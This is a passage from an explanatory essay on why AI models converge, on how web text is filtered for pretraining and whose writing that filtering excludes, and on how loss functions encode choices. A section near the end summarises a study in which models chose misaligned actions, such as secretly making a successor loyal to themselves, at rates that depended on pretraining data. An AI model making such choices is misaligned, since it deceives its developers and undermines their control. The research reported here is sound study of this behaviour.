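For example, a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. After this correction, the growth of CKA and similar global measures with model size largely disappeared. Agreement about which items were neighbours remained and still grew, but agreement about how far away the neighbours were did not. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which things are near each other rather than on a complete geometry.

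### Disagreement over the measures

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, object that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They added a global measure that ignores distances. It finds the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items in each model, then checks how many links two models share. This agreement also remained after calibration and generally grew with model size. When they required the lengths of the shared links to match too, both the agreement and its growth with size weakened. They concluded that models converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

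*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) tries to reconcile these findings by treating the measures as tests of different strictness. Suppose one model places three items at 0, 1 and 3 on a line, and another places them at 0, 1 and 10. Every item has the same nearest neighbour in both models, but the distances differ. The models can therefore pass a test of neighbours and fail a test of distances without contradiction. Shi and colleagues note that the Platonic hypothesis, in its ideal form, claims agreement on all distances, while the evidence for it came from a much weaker test of neighbours.

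They also weaken both of the other papers' conclusions. The shortest network always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared were of this kind, so You and colleagues' global measure mostly repeats a local one. Gröger and colleagues subtract the chance level for the best pair of layers, but that level can itself grow with the size of the model, so subtracting it can remove a real trend. In one family of language models, this calibration turned a CKA trend of 0.68 into one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the language model, the trend kept its direction after calibration. They think global convergence remains an open question, which seems right. All sides accept that larger models agree more about neighbours, at least for the pairs of pictures and captions they studied.

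It is less clear how much of the similarity comes from training. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared 16 language models on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. As a control, they also compared untrained networks with random weights. The untrained networks were more similar to each other, with a CKA of 0.864, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones. Usama and Chang infer that much of the similarity between language models comes from their architecture.

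The chance level that Gröger and colleagues describe could account for a large part of that score, because the CKA here is the plain version, and networks of this size typically have thousands of numbers for each of at most 800 problems. If training concentrates a representation in fewer directions, it would lower the chance level, so a trained pair could score lower while having more in common. The result is still a useful warning that a CKA of 0.8 means little until somebody has checked what untrained networks would score.

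Usama and Chang also split each model's layers at the point where its representation first gave some indication of whether its answer would be correct. CKA averaged 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it, so the models were more alike in how they took in a problem than in how they arrived at an answer. They were also slightly more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830), although the reverse was true for mathematics. If models agree because they all approach reality, one would expect them to agree most on the problems they get right.

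### What agreement would show

If larger models do become more alike, the reason may be that they are all discovering the structure of the world, or that their builders make similar choices. Most large language models are transformers that learn to predict text, and much of that text comes from the same public web pages. People who take photographs and people who caption them also tend to notice the same things. A vision model trained without captions could therefore agree with a language model about which things are similar because both learned from human choices of subject.

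Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, argue that agreement between models can't even establish what the models represent. They draw on a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Suppose a state in somebody's brain occurs whenever they see a dog, and also when they see a horse in bad light. The correlation alone doesn't determine whether the state means "dog" and is sometimes mistaken, or means "dog, or horse in bad light" and is always right. To tell which, we need to know how the rest of the system uses the state, and comparing two models' tables of similarities doesn't show this. Landau and Keren think the evidence is compatible with a weaker claim, that models trained on large data sets develop similar useful structures.

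A defender of the Platonic hypothesis could accept this and reply that useful structures are useful because the world is a certain way. That is plausible, especially for things like the shapes of objects, which affect any photograph, but less so for categories that depend on a culture or a profession. If the world is responsible, models should still converge when their training data come from separate sources and their architectures have little in common, whereas agreement should drop if shared choices are responsible. Michaelov and colleagues varied the architecture but trained their own models on identical text, and the other text they looked at was also a large collection of English, so their results can't distinguish between the two explanations.

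Agreement on a test doesn't guarantee agreement in use, either. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google described a problem that they called underspecification, in which a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere. One of their examples was an epidemic. In the SIR equations, nearly everyone is susceptible at the start, so $S/N$ is close to 1 and

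$$\frac{dI}{dt}\approx(\beta-\gamma)\,I .$$

The early case counts therefore determine only the difference between $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Infections grow at a rate of 0.2 per day both in a model with $\beta=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.1$ and in one with $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.3$. Both models fit the first weeks equally well, and a test on held-out days from those weeks can't distinguish them. But the first predicts that infections will start to fall when a third of people are still susceptible, and the second predicts that they will when 60% are.

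D'Amour and colleagues found the same thing in neural networks. They trained copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. The copies had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test photographs, but varied much more on photographs with blurring or other damage. Copies of a network for detecting eye disease varied similarly on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. These networks had the same architecture, data and training objective, so even complete agreement among builders about design would not have removed the difference. To choose between the copies, someone had to know that clinics use different cameras, and then collect images from another type.

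## Whether the selection of training data can be avoided

When Michaelov and colleagues trained three architectures on the same text, the models made very similar predictions. If that holds more widely, a language model's predictions depend more on its training text than on its architecture. Most of that text is used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of text taken mostly from the web. There is too much text to sort by hand, so builders use programs to filter it. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) remark in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* that people often treat this filtering as fairly neutral preparation, though it requires a judgement about which text is good enough.

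### From a web page to training text

Three invented documents can serve as examples. The first is a page from an online textbook that explains the tides with an equation and a table. The second is an answer on a home-repair forum that explains how to free a stuck radiator valve and includes one swear word aimed at the manufacturer. The third is a diary that a retired fisherman keeps in Shetland dialect on a free blogging site. A typical entry reads, "Da wadder wis coorse da day, an I wis blyde ta win hame" (the weather was rough today, and I was glad to get home).

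A crawler is a program that follows links and saves the pages it finds. Many builders start from Common Crawl, a public archive that publishes a new snapshot of the web about once a month. Builders who use it implicitly assume that the text worth having is public, linked from other pages, and on sites that allow crawlers. A crawler may miss a diary that hardly anyone links to, and a textbook's publisher may block AI crawlers. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester et al., 2025) reports that the number of sites blocking them has risen sharply since mid-2023.

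Some builders reject web pages by their addresses before examining the text. For *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023), researchers used a blocklist of 4.6 million domains and a score for suspicious words in the address. They also left out Wikipedia because they expected builders to add a clean copy later. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) uses a blocklist that schools normally use to control what pupils can open. The list's adult section has about 3.7 million entries, including several social networks, because their users sometimes post adult material. For *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024), researchers set the thresholds for their own list by hand and preferred to block too much. They acknowledge that the list includes many harmless sites. A harmless page, such as the fisherman's diary, could therefore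 be excluded because of what other people post on the same blogging site.

The next program extracts the text from the page's code and is meant to leave out menus and advertisements. It has to infer which part is the main text, which is easy for a news article. On the forum, the answer appears below somebody else's question, so the program might misclassify it as a reader's comment. The textbook's equation may be an image, and its table may come out as a column of disconnected numbers.

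The next step is language identification, in which a classifier estimates the probability that the text is in each language it has learned. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that C4, a corpus from the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl, required a probability of at least 99% for English. This test works for text in the standard form of one language, but the diary would probably fail it.

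The next filters are rules that anyone can read. The C4 program removed lines with fewer than three words or without closing punctuation, and whole pages with fewer than five sentences. It also removed any page that contained a word from a public list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words. These rules assume that good text consists of complete, polite sentences. They would remove the headings and table from the textbook page, and the whole forum answer because it contains a swear word. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) describes another common rule, which requires at least two occurrences of words from the list "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have" and "with". The fisherman writes "da", "ta" and "an", so his entry about the weather contains none of the listed words and would be removed.

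Removing duplicates from training data assumes that a second copy adds nothing. That is sensible for cookie notices, but if twenty teachers have copied a page about tides onto their own sites, the copies are evidence that people found it useful, and removing them discards that evidence.

The quality filter is a rule or classifier that decides which of the remaining documents are good enough. A simple version counts words and short phrases. If $x_k$ records how often phrase $k$ occurs in a document, the score is

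$$P(\text{high quality}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-b-\sum_k w_k x_k\big)} .$$

Training sets the weights $w_k$ and the constant $b$ so that examples of good text score high and ordinary web pages score low. The examples therefore define quality, and somebody has to pick them. Training this way also assumes that a random web page is a fair example of bad writing.

Finally, builders decide how much of each source the model will read. If source $i$ has $n_i$ tokens and the model reads it $r_i$ times, its share of the reading is

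$$\frac{r_i n_i}{\sum_j r_j n_j} .$$

In a dataset with 900 billion tokens of web text and 25 billion of textbooks, textbooks make up less than 3%. Training on them four times raises their share to 10%. Choosing $r_i$, the number of passes over source $i$, means judging how much a page of textbook is worth compared with a page of anything else. Leaving every $r_i$ at 1 is also a choice, since it gives the most influence to whoever publishes the most.

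The RefinedWeb pipeline dropped about half of its documents because they weren't in English, then 24% of the rest for poor quality and 12% as duplicates.

### Whose writing passes

A similar problem arose earlier with pictures. ImageNet, the photograph collection behind the contest that neural networks won in 2012, took its categories from WordNet, a database of English words and the relations between them. WordNet includes nouns for kinds of people, some of them insults, so ImageNet paired insults with photographs of people. In 2019 its makers reviewed their categories for people and removed more than half as offensive or sensitive. They also judged that most of the others named something a photograph can't show, such as being a philanthropist. This is a clear case of what Termine and colleagues call theory-infection, because any network that learned these categories also learned WordNet's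 way of sorting people.

The C4 blocklist did harm by removing text. Dodge and colleagues rebuilt the corpus without the list, compared the two versions, and found that the list had removed 30 million documents and 42 billion tokens, about a fifth of the text that had survived the other rules. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens and the surviving ones about 430, probably because a longer document has more chances to contain a forbidden word. They also found that the list removed a disproportionate amount of text in African American English and text about gay and transgender people. The list applies regardless of who uses a word or why, so it removes pages from a support group and a pornographic site alike if they contain a listed word.

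OpenAI described the classifier it used to filter GPT-3's training data for quality but did not release it, so Gururangan and colleagues built a copy. Their examples of good text came from Wikipedia, a large collection of books, and web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Their examples of ordinary text came from Common Crawl. The copy distinguished the two with about 92% accuracy.

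They then ran the filter on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. Because all the articles come from schools, differences in score give some indication of which features raise or lower the score within one kind of writing. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher on average than one about food, after allowing for length and pronouns. Articles about sport scored 25 points higher. Using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by about 9. On these figures, the forum answer and the diary, which can hardly avoid "I", would both score lower because of their pronouns.

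Newspapers from larger schools, and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas, also tended to score higher. The filter scored only the text, so students at well-funded schools apparently write more like the journalists and encyclopedia editors who supplied the examples. The schools aren't a random sample, since all of them used the same website template. Gururangan and colleagues did not train a language model on the filtered text, so their study shows whose writing the filter tends to select but not how that selection affects a model's behavior.

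They checked whether the filter might be tracking quality in some ordinary sense. Its scores did not line up with ratings of news sites for factual accuracy, marks in standardized tests, or literary prizes. They conclude that no corpus is truly general-purpose, because what counts as good text depends on its intended use. That seems right, since a builder has a good reason to use this filter for a model that will write encyclopedia articles but not for one that needs to understand teenagers.

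### Newer definitions of quality

Two newer classifiers have become standard, and they define quality differently. The classifier from DataComp-LM (DCLM), a project for comparing training sets, learns to separate ordinary web pages from two collections of explanations. These are ELI5, from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple answers, and OpenHermes, a set of instructions and replies written mostly by language models. For FineWeb-Edu, researchers asked the language model Llama 3 to rate web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings. The forum answer about the valve would presumably do well on the first measure and the textbook page on the second, while the diary would do badly on both.

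Both filters pick out useful text, at least by the usual tests. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on FineWeb-Edu needed only a tenth as much text to match models trained on 350 billion tokens of unselected English. It is less clear why such filters work. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) argues against the obvious explanation, that the filters find web pages resembling the good examples.

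Write $p_{HQ}(x)$ for how common a kind of document is in the high-quality examples and $p_{LQ}(x)$ for how common it is on the web. With equal numbers of examples from each, the best possible classifier gives the score

$$s(x)=\frac{p_{HQ}(x)}{p_{HQ}(x)+p_{LQ}(x)} .$$

Suppose one kind of explanation makes up 40 in every million of the good examples and 20 in every million web pages. Its score is $40/(40+20)$, or about 0.67. A rarer kind makes up 10 in every million of the good examples and 1 in every million web pages, so its score is $10/(10+1)$, or about 0.91. The filter ranks the rarer kind higher, although the first kind is four times as common in the good examples. This is because a document's score depends on how rare its kind is on the web as well as how common it is in the good examples.

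To test this, Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections. Accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, generally rose as the filter became stricter. But for most sets of good examples, stricter filtering eventually made the models worse at predicting those examples, and in two cases worse than a model trained on unselected text. Training on the filter's selections could also work better than training on the good examples themselves, even when those were plentiful. The filter in effect also gave more weight to the good examples least like the web, and these happened to be closest to the test questions.

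Nait Saada and colleagues propose a stricter definition of quality, under which a model trained on clean text should do better on dirty text than a model trained on the dirty text itself. This was true when they mixed clean and corrupted documents themselves, but not when they used the filters' rankings, which suggests that the filters' scores mostly track style and subject matter. Among the sets of examples they tried, ARC-Easy itself raised ARC-Easy scores the most.

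### Carrying English quality into other languages

Most languages have too few good examples to train a classifier of their own, so researchers have tried to reuse English classifiers. In *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026) used a language model to translate a random 0.1% of the web text in each of 100 languages into English. They scored the translations with the DCLM and FineWeb-Edu classifiers, then trained a small network to predict those scores from the original text, so the final filter needs no translation. They used this filter to keep the top 10% of documents in each language.

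A model with a billion parameters averaged 41.4% over nine tests when trained on text selected by the adapted FineWeb-Edu filter, compared with 38.5% when trained on text that had passed only simple rules. As one would expect from a filter that selects educational writing, the largest gain was on English school science questions, from 38.8% to 49.0%, while the score for choosing the most likely continuation of an everyday scene barely changed (54.3% to 54.7%).

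Sabolčec and colleagues also checked whether an American idea of education had crowded out local knowledge. On a test of cultural knowledge, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 61.6% with their filter and 61.4% with a filter built from multilingual examples. A version that had learned only from English text scored 59.3%. They conclude that the adaptation itself adds no regional or cultural bias, provided that the English classifier has none. That condition is important because their cultural test compared one quality filter with another, so it can't show how quality filtering itself affects cultural knowledge. A separate test of regional knowledge did include text without a quality filter, and there filtering helped slightly. The filtered text also supplied only the model's last 63 billion training tokens, after about 9.5 trillion others.

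Turki and colleagues make the assumption behind this work explicit by hypothesizing that quality is a measurable density of information and logical coherence, not a matter of preference. If so, a classifier should recognize quality in a language it wasn't trained on. They trained one on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic and applied it to French. Its ranking of French pages correlated at 0.88 with that of a French classifier, and a model trained on the pages it selected did slightly better on average than one trained on the French classifier's selections.

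Turki and colleagues say they can't tell whether the classifier responds to meaning or to formatting. Many of the good examples were exam questions, instructions with replies, or chats with an assistant, which have a similar layout in every language. The good examples also included questions from two families of tests, MMLU and INCLUDE, that the researchers later used to score the models, so "quality" here partly means resemblance to an exam. The negative examples came from random web pages, which they assume to be mostly boilerplate, informal prose or noise. A diary counts as informal prose in any language, so a filter that works across a hundred languages can exclude diaries in all of them.

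### The case for no filter

Builders could avoid these definitions by training on everything, and early evidence suggested that this might be reasonable. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, found that strict filtering of Common Crawl could make a model worse on a wide range of tasks. He suspected that the filter's score only approximated what the builder wanted, and that selecting too strictly for a high score eventually harmed the real goal.

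*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* is the best evidence so far that builders can drop the filter. Its title refers to Sutton's essay, whose argument it extends to filters. Mohri and colleagues started with all of Common Crawl before 2023, a pool of 240 trillion tokens. That was too much for them to train on, so they drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens and applied five filters to it.

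| Filter | Documents it keeps | Share of text left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Those that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Those without many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Those with at least two common English words from a short list | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Those that pass the first three filters and some similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb documents that also survive removal of duplicates and the DCLM classifier | 2.1% |

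They trained transformers of different sizes on each version and on the unfiltered pool, and let them reread the text many times. Then they compared the best results, whatever the cost. The measure was the average loss on three other collections of text. With 15 million parameters, the model trained on the pool did badly and showed no sign of overtaking the first four filtered versions. From 330 million parameters upwards, the pool beat all five filters after enough training. The lowest loss of all was 3.37, for a model with a billion parameters trained on the pool. (It was about as uncertain as somebody choosing among 29 equally likely tokens.)

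DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because 2.1% of 670 million tokens is only about 14 million. Mohri and colleagues therefore increased it to 100 million tokens, and the pool still gave better results with a large enough model and enough training.

To see how the result changes with scale, they defined a crossing point. For a model with $M$ parameters and a pool of $m$ tokens, it is the smallest number of training tokens at which the pool beats the best result from filtered text:

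$$N^{*}(M,m)=\min\Big\{N:\ \ell_{\text{pool}}(M,N)<\min_{N'}\ell_{\text{filtered}}(M,N')\Big\} .$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, and the filtered text is the RefinedWeb version. A one-billion-parameter model reached the crossing point after about one pass through the 670-million-token pool. It needed about three passes with 2 billion tokens and about ten with 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model reached the crossing point on the smallest pool but never on the largest. The number of passes needed fell quickly as models grew, up to 7 billion parameters. So filtering becomes more useful as the pool grows, unless the model grows too.

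Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to the whole of Common Crawl. They predict that unfiltered data would beat RefinedWeb at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations of training, where training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token ($C=6MN$). They estimate that the largest pretraining runs use around $5\times10^{26}$ operations, and cite a forecast of $10^{29}$ by 2030. In one version of their projection, which assumes 600 training tokens per parameter, $10^{30}$ operations are enough to train a model of about 17 trillion parameters on all of Common Crawl about 42 times over.

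The experiments are careful, and the result for small pools seems solid. The projection to the full pool deserves much less confidence, because that pool is 24,000 times larger than the largest one Mohri and colleagues tested. Duplicates are also rarer in a small sample than in the whole archive, and the models were plain transformers without post-training. The researchers themselves say that, for now, builders short of computing power should expect to keep filtering, which is nearly the opposite of the headline.

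### Why junk does so little harm

Mohri and colleagues tested whether bad text spoils a model by deliberately adding some to the training pool. In one experiment they added random strings of 10,000 made-up words, and in another they added extra web pages with the words of each page shuffled. Both kinds of junk hurt the smallest model. At 330 million parameters, models trained with the shuffled pages eventually did better than those trained without them, except when the junk was eight times the size of the original pool, and the researchers expected that model to catch up too. A shuffled page about France still has "Paris" and "France" close together, so it carries some information. A large model also has enough capacity to learn that some pages are gibberish and to treat them separately.

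False statements are a different matter. A model that often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it. Mohri and colleagues describe when a filter helps with a simple model of prediction. Suppose a share $P$ of the relevant text gives the right answer, and a filter keeps a share $t$ of the right text and a share $f$ of the wrong. After filtering, the share that is right becomes

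$$P'=\frac{Pt}{Pt+(1-P)f} .$$

If 90% of the text is accurate and a filter keeps 20% of the accurate text and 10% of the inaccurate text, the accurate share rises to about 95%. If the filter keeps only 5% of the accurate text and 10% of the inaccurate text, that share falls to about 82%. So a filter improves accuracy only if it keeps a larger fraction of the accurate text than of the inaccurate text, and a filter that selects for good style might not do this.

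They think the web is accurate enough that this matters little. They matched pages to exam questions by keyword and asked a language model to judge them. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages supported the right answer and 0.14 contradicted it, and the figures for biology, genetics and world religions were similar or better. But these questions cover textbook facts with agreed answers. On subjects that are disputed or that most writers get wrong, training on everything favours whatever people have written most often.

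### What remains chosen without a filter

Even the unfiltered pool depends on decisions about what to write. Rogers (2026) quotes Sutton himself saying in September 2025 that language models use massive computation but are also "a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". People write about what interests them, in the languages and places where they have the means to publish. Dodge and colleagues found that 51.3% of C4's pages were hosted in the United States. India hosted 3.4% as many pages as the United States, and Nigeria 0.03%, though both have tens of millions of English speakers. These figures probably exaggerate the imbalance, because many people rent servers abroad and C4 had already been filtered. Dropping the filters still wouldn't remove the imbalance, because some of the missing pages were never written.

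What a model learns also depends on the balance of sources. Dodge and colleagues counted positive and negative words in paragraphs that mention Jewish or Arab people. In C4 as a whole, 73.2% of such words near "Jewish" were positive, against 65.7% near "Arab". The gap was 4.5 points in articles from the *New York Times*, and there was none in articles from Al Jazeera. A builder who weights every page by its length accepts the crawl's balance of sources. The largest source in C4 was Google's patent site, which included patents machine-translated into English. The quantity of patents seems to be the only reason to give them more influence than any newspaper.

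The crawl is a selection too. Mohri and colleagues used pages from before 2023, which contain little text by language models. They extracted the text with one program, resiliparse, and whatever it discarded was missing from the "unfiltered" pool.

Some builders select text for reasons unrelated to quality. Kandpal and colleagues collected only text that is in the public domain or that its owners have released under an open licence. Their 30 sources include American patents back to 1782, British parliamentary debates, books from before 1929 and over a million transcribed videos. They left out text whose licence forbids commercial use, and collections whose licences they didn't trust. Two 7-billion-parameter models they trained on this text did about as well as Meta's early Llama models of the same size, which had similar computing budgets. Respecting copyright is a respectable reason to select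 text, but it means that copyright law determines which books, and so which decades, the model learns most from.

Somebody also has to decide how to measure success. Mohri and colleagues scored their models on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of synthetic texts. The first had passed through a word blocklist and the second through a filter for educational value. All three are in English, even though the English filter had rejected nearly three quarters of the pool. In one way this makes their result more impressive, because models trained on the unfiltered pool did better on text that the filters' designers would have approved of. But it also means that they had moved the filter from the training data to the test. If the fisherman's diary were in the pool, a model could learn from it, but its score would reflect only what helped it predict standard English. If they had measured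 the loss on dialect, the crossing point might have come much earlier.

### A controlled change of content

All of this would matter less if a model's behaviour didn't depend on what it read in pretraining. Builders usually shape behaviour afterwards, in post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested whether web text about AI affects how a model behaves as an AI. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters and kept everything else as similar as they could:

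- The baseline read 500 billion tokens of DCLM text, followed by 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text.
- For the second model, they removed pages about AI and about sinister non-human minds, such as the computer HAL 9000. This affected 9.3% of the main text, which they replaced with other pages.
- The third read the baseline's text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave badly.
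- The fourth read the baseline's text plus about 1% of synthetic documents in which AI systems face the same temptations and behave well.

Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its successor and can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own. They call the second kind of choice misaligned. The baseline model made the misaligned choice 45% of the time, and the model trained without pages about AI made it 31% of the time. The documents about bad behaviour raised the rate to 51%, and those about good behaviour lowered it to 9%.

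The synthetic documents dealt with the same situations as these questions, so the fourth model might simply have learned the answers. Tice and colleagues had therefore set aside 1,503 textbook-based questions and written no documents for them. The baseline chose the misaligned action 40% of the time on these questions, compared with 22% for the model trained without pages about AI and 6% for the fourth model. The documents about bad behaviour did not change the rate on these questions.

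A model that picked at random would score 50%, so the baseline's 45% may reflect near-random choice more than a harmful tendency. For the same reason, the rise to 51% is weak evidence that training on stories about malicious AI makes models behave harmfully. The falls to 31% and 9% are harder to attribute to random choice. The 31% came from removing ordinary web pages that nobody had written to influence a model, which makes it particularly relevant to whether selection can be avoided. However, each model was trained only once, so the chance variation in these figures is unknown.

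The differences also persisted after post-training. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the baseline still made the misaligned choice 34% of the time and the fourth model 9%. The third model ended up better than the baseline. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model trained on a lot of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. If so, removing unpleasant text can backfire, and builders can't predict a document's effect just from whether its message is good.

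Adding the good documents lowered average scores on seven general tests by 2 to 4 percentage points. Multiple-choice answers from small models are also very different from what an assistant does over hours of work, and the post-training was simpler than what the leading companies use. Tice and colleagues call their baseline "unfiltered", meaning that they hadn't removed the pages about AI. Its main text came from DCLM, whose makers had tuned their selection on tests such as MMLU and ARC-Easy. That tuning may explain some of the small loss in general ability, since adding almost anything to a mixture tuned for a test is likely to lower the score on that test.

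## Whether a learned system can be free of an objective

The models that Tice and colleagues tested chose between good and bad actions, but choosing an answer on a test doesn't show that a model wants anything. "Objective" can mean the designer's purpose, the training objective, or a goal that the finished system pursues. A chess program has all three. Its maker may want to sell it to schools, and training adjusts it to win more games. The finished program pursues checkmate, in the sense that it finds another route when its opponent blocks the first. The postal digit reader had a designer's purpose and a training objective, but no goal of its own.

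People who say that a system has no objective usually mean that it pursues no goal, and for many systems they are right. But they are wrong if they conclude that nobody decided what the system should be good at.

### How a loss function ranks mistakes

Suppose a bus was 1, 1, 1, 1 and 11 minutes late on the last five days, and a program has to summarize these delays $x_i$ with a single prediction $q$. With squared error, training minimizes $\sum_i (q-x_i)^2$. The slope of this sum is $2\sum_i (q-x_i)$, which is zero when $q$ is the mean, so the program predicts 3. With absolute error, training minimizes $\sum_i |q-x_i|$ instead. Raising $q$ slightly above 1 moves it closer to one delay and further from the other four, so the program predicts 1, the median. If the builder chose to minimize the largest error, the program would predict 6.

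| Prediction | Sum of squared errors | Sum of absolute errors | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 80 | 16 | 8 |
| 6 | 125 | 25 | 5 |

Squared error makes one miss of eight minutes as bad as sixteen misses of two minutes, while absolute error makes it as bad as four. The list of delays gives no reason to prefer either weighting. A manager who adds up lost time needs the mean, since five days at 3 minutes gives the correct total of 15. A passenger who wants to know about a typical morning is better off with the median, and one with a train to catch might prefer an estimate of 6 minutes, or even 11. When delays spread symmetrically around the middle, the mean and median agree, which may be why builders can use a standard loss for years without noticing that they chose it. AlphaFold 2's designers chose deliberately when they capped the penalty for any one atom.

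A program can give a probability for every possible delay instead of a single number, but somebody still has to decide that it should predict delay.

### When cost stood in for need

American health systems run schemes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Because the schemes are expensive, health systems use commercial software to choose the patients. By industry estimates, such tools assess roughly 200 million people a year. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) obtained one such algorithm's predictions and the data behind them. Their main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015.

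The hospital automatically selected patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their own doctors, who considered whether they would benefit. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score.

The algorithm was good at the task its developers had set. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets With Subgroup Learnability* (2025) notes that it predicted costs equally well for Black and White patients. But the hospital wanted to find people who needed care, and cost measures the care they receive. Across the whole sample, Black patients averaged 1.90 active chronic illnesses and $8,442 a year in costs, compared with 1.20 illnesses and $7,540 for White patients. That is about $4,400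 per illness for Black patients and $6,300 for White patients, though the comparison is crude because some illnesses cost far more to treat than others. Black patients also made fewer outpatient visits and nearly twice as many emergency visits. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* attributes the difference to unequal access to health care, which makes White patients more likely to seek treatment than equally sick patients from racial minorities.

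Choosing cost as the target meant adopting the theory that people who cost more are sicker. The theory is reasonable, but it fails where people with the same illness get different amounts of treatment. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a correction in which sicker Black patients replaced healthier White patients until those at the margin were equally ill, which raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. An earlier account of the research, *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm that Guides Health Decisions* (2019), attributes the bias to the objective function rather than the data or the prediction method. A better learning method would only have predicted cost more accurately.

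Predicting illness instead of cost would have been an improvement, but it also depends on judgements. For example, a count of chronic conditions gives arthritis and heart failure one point each. The health systems also assumed that the patients with the greatest needs would gain the most from extra care, which may be false for patients whom extra nurses can't help. Cost had some merit as a target because health systems value these schemes partly for saving money, but it fitted that purpose much better than the purpose of helping the patients with the greatest needs.

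### What next-token prediction counts as a mistake

The training objective of a language model in pretraining seems less open to this problem, because the target is simply whatever comes next in the text. For a text of $T$ tokens, the usual loss is

$$L=-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log_2 p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1/2 costs one bit and a probability of 1/8 costs three. Like squared error for a single event, this log loss is lowest on average when the model reports the true probabilities, so it doesn't reward exaggeration.

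The loss gives every token the same weight. Suppose each of the ten words in the instruction "Take 5 milligrams of the drug with food each morning" is a token. A model that gives every word a probability of 0.5 has a total loss of 10 bits. Another model gives the dose a probability of only 0.2 and each of the other nine words 0.56, for a total of about 9.85 bits. The second model is better by this measure, even though the first is more likely to get the dose right, which matters more to a patient. Equal weight per token also gives long documents, such as the patents in C4, more influence than short ones.

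The weighting matters only because real models make errors, and it affects which errors training removes. A model also scores better on the measure by matching what somebody wrote, whether or not the text was true or useful to the person now asking.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, used this objective to predict where language models would fail. They reasoned that a system trained on word statistics would tend to produce common text even in tasks where probability should be irrelevant. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, such as decoding a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding method is the same whether the message is a sensible sentence or gibberish. GPT-4 decoded 51% of the messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence, but only 13% when it was an improbable string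 of words. Its accuracy at reversing a list of words also fell, from 97% to 53%, when the answer was improbable.

They explain the effect with Bayes's theorem:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\propto P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\,P(\text{output}).$$

Only one message fits a given cipher text, so the probability of the cipher text given the message should settle the answer. But a model estimates that probability imperfectly, which leaves several candidates, and the prior probability of each message then favours the most ordinary sentence. When "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning." was encoded with a shift of 12, GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 decoded the same sentence correctly with a shift of 13, which people use on web forums to hide spoilers and which is over 100 times as common online as a shift of 12.

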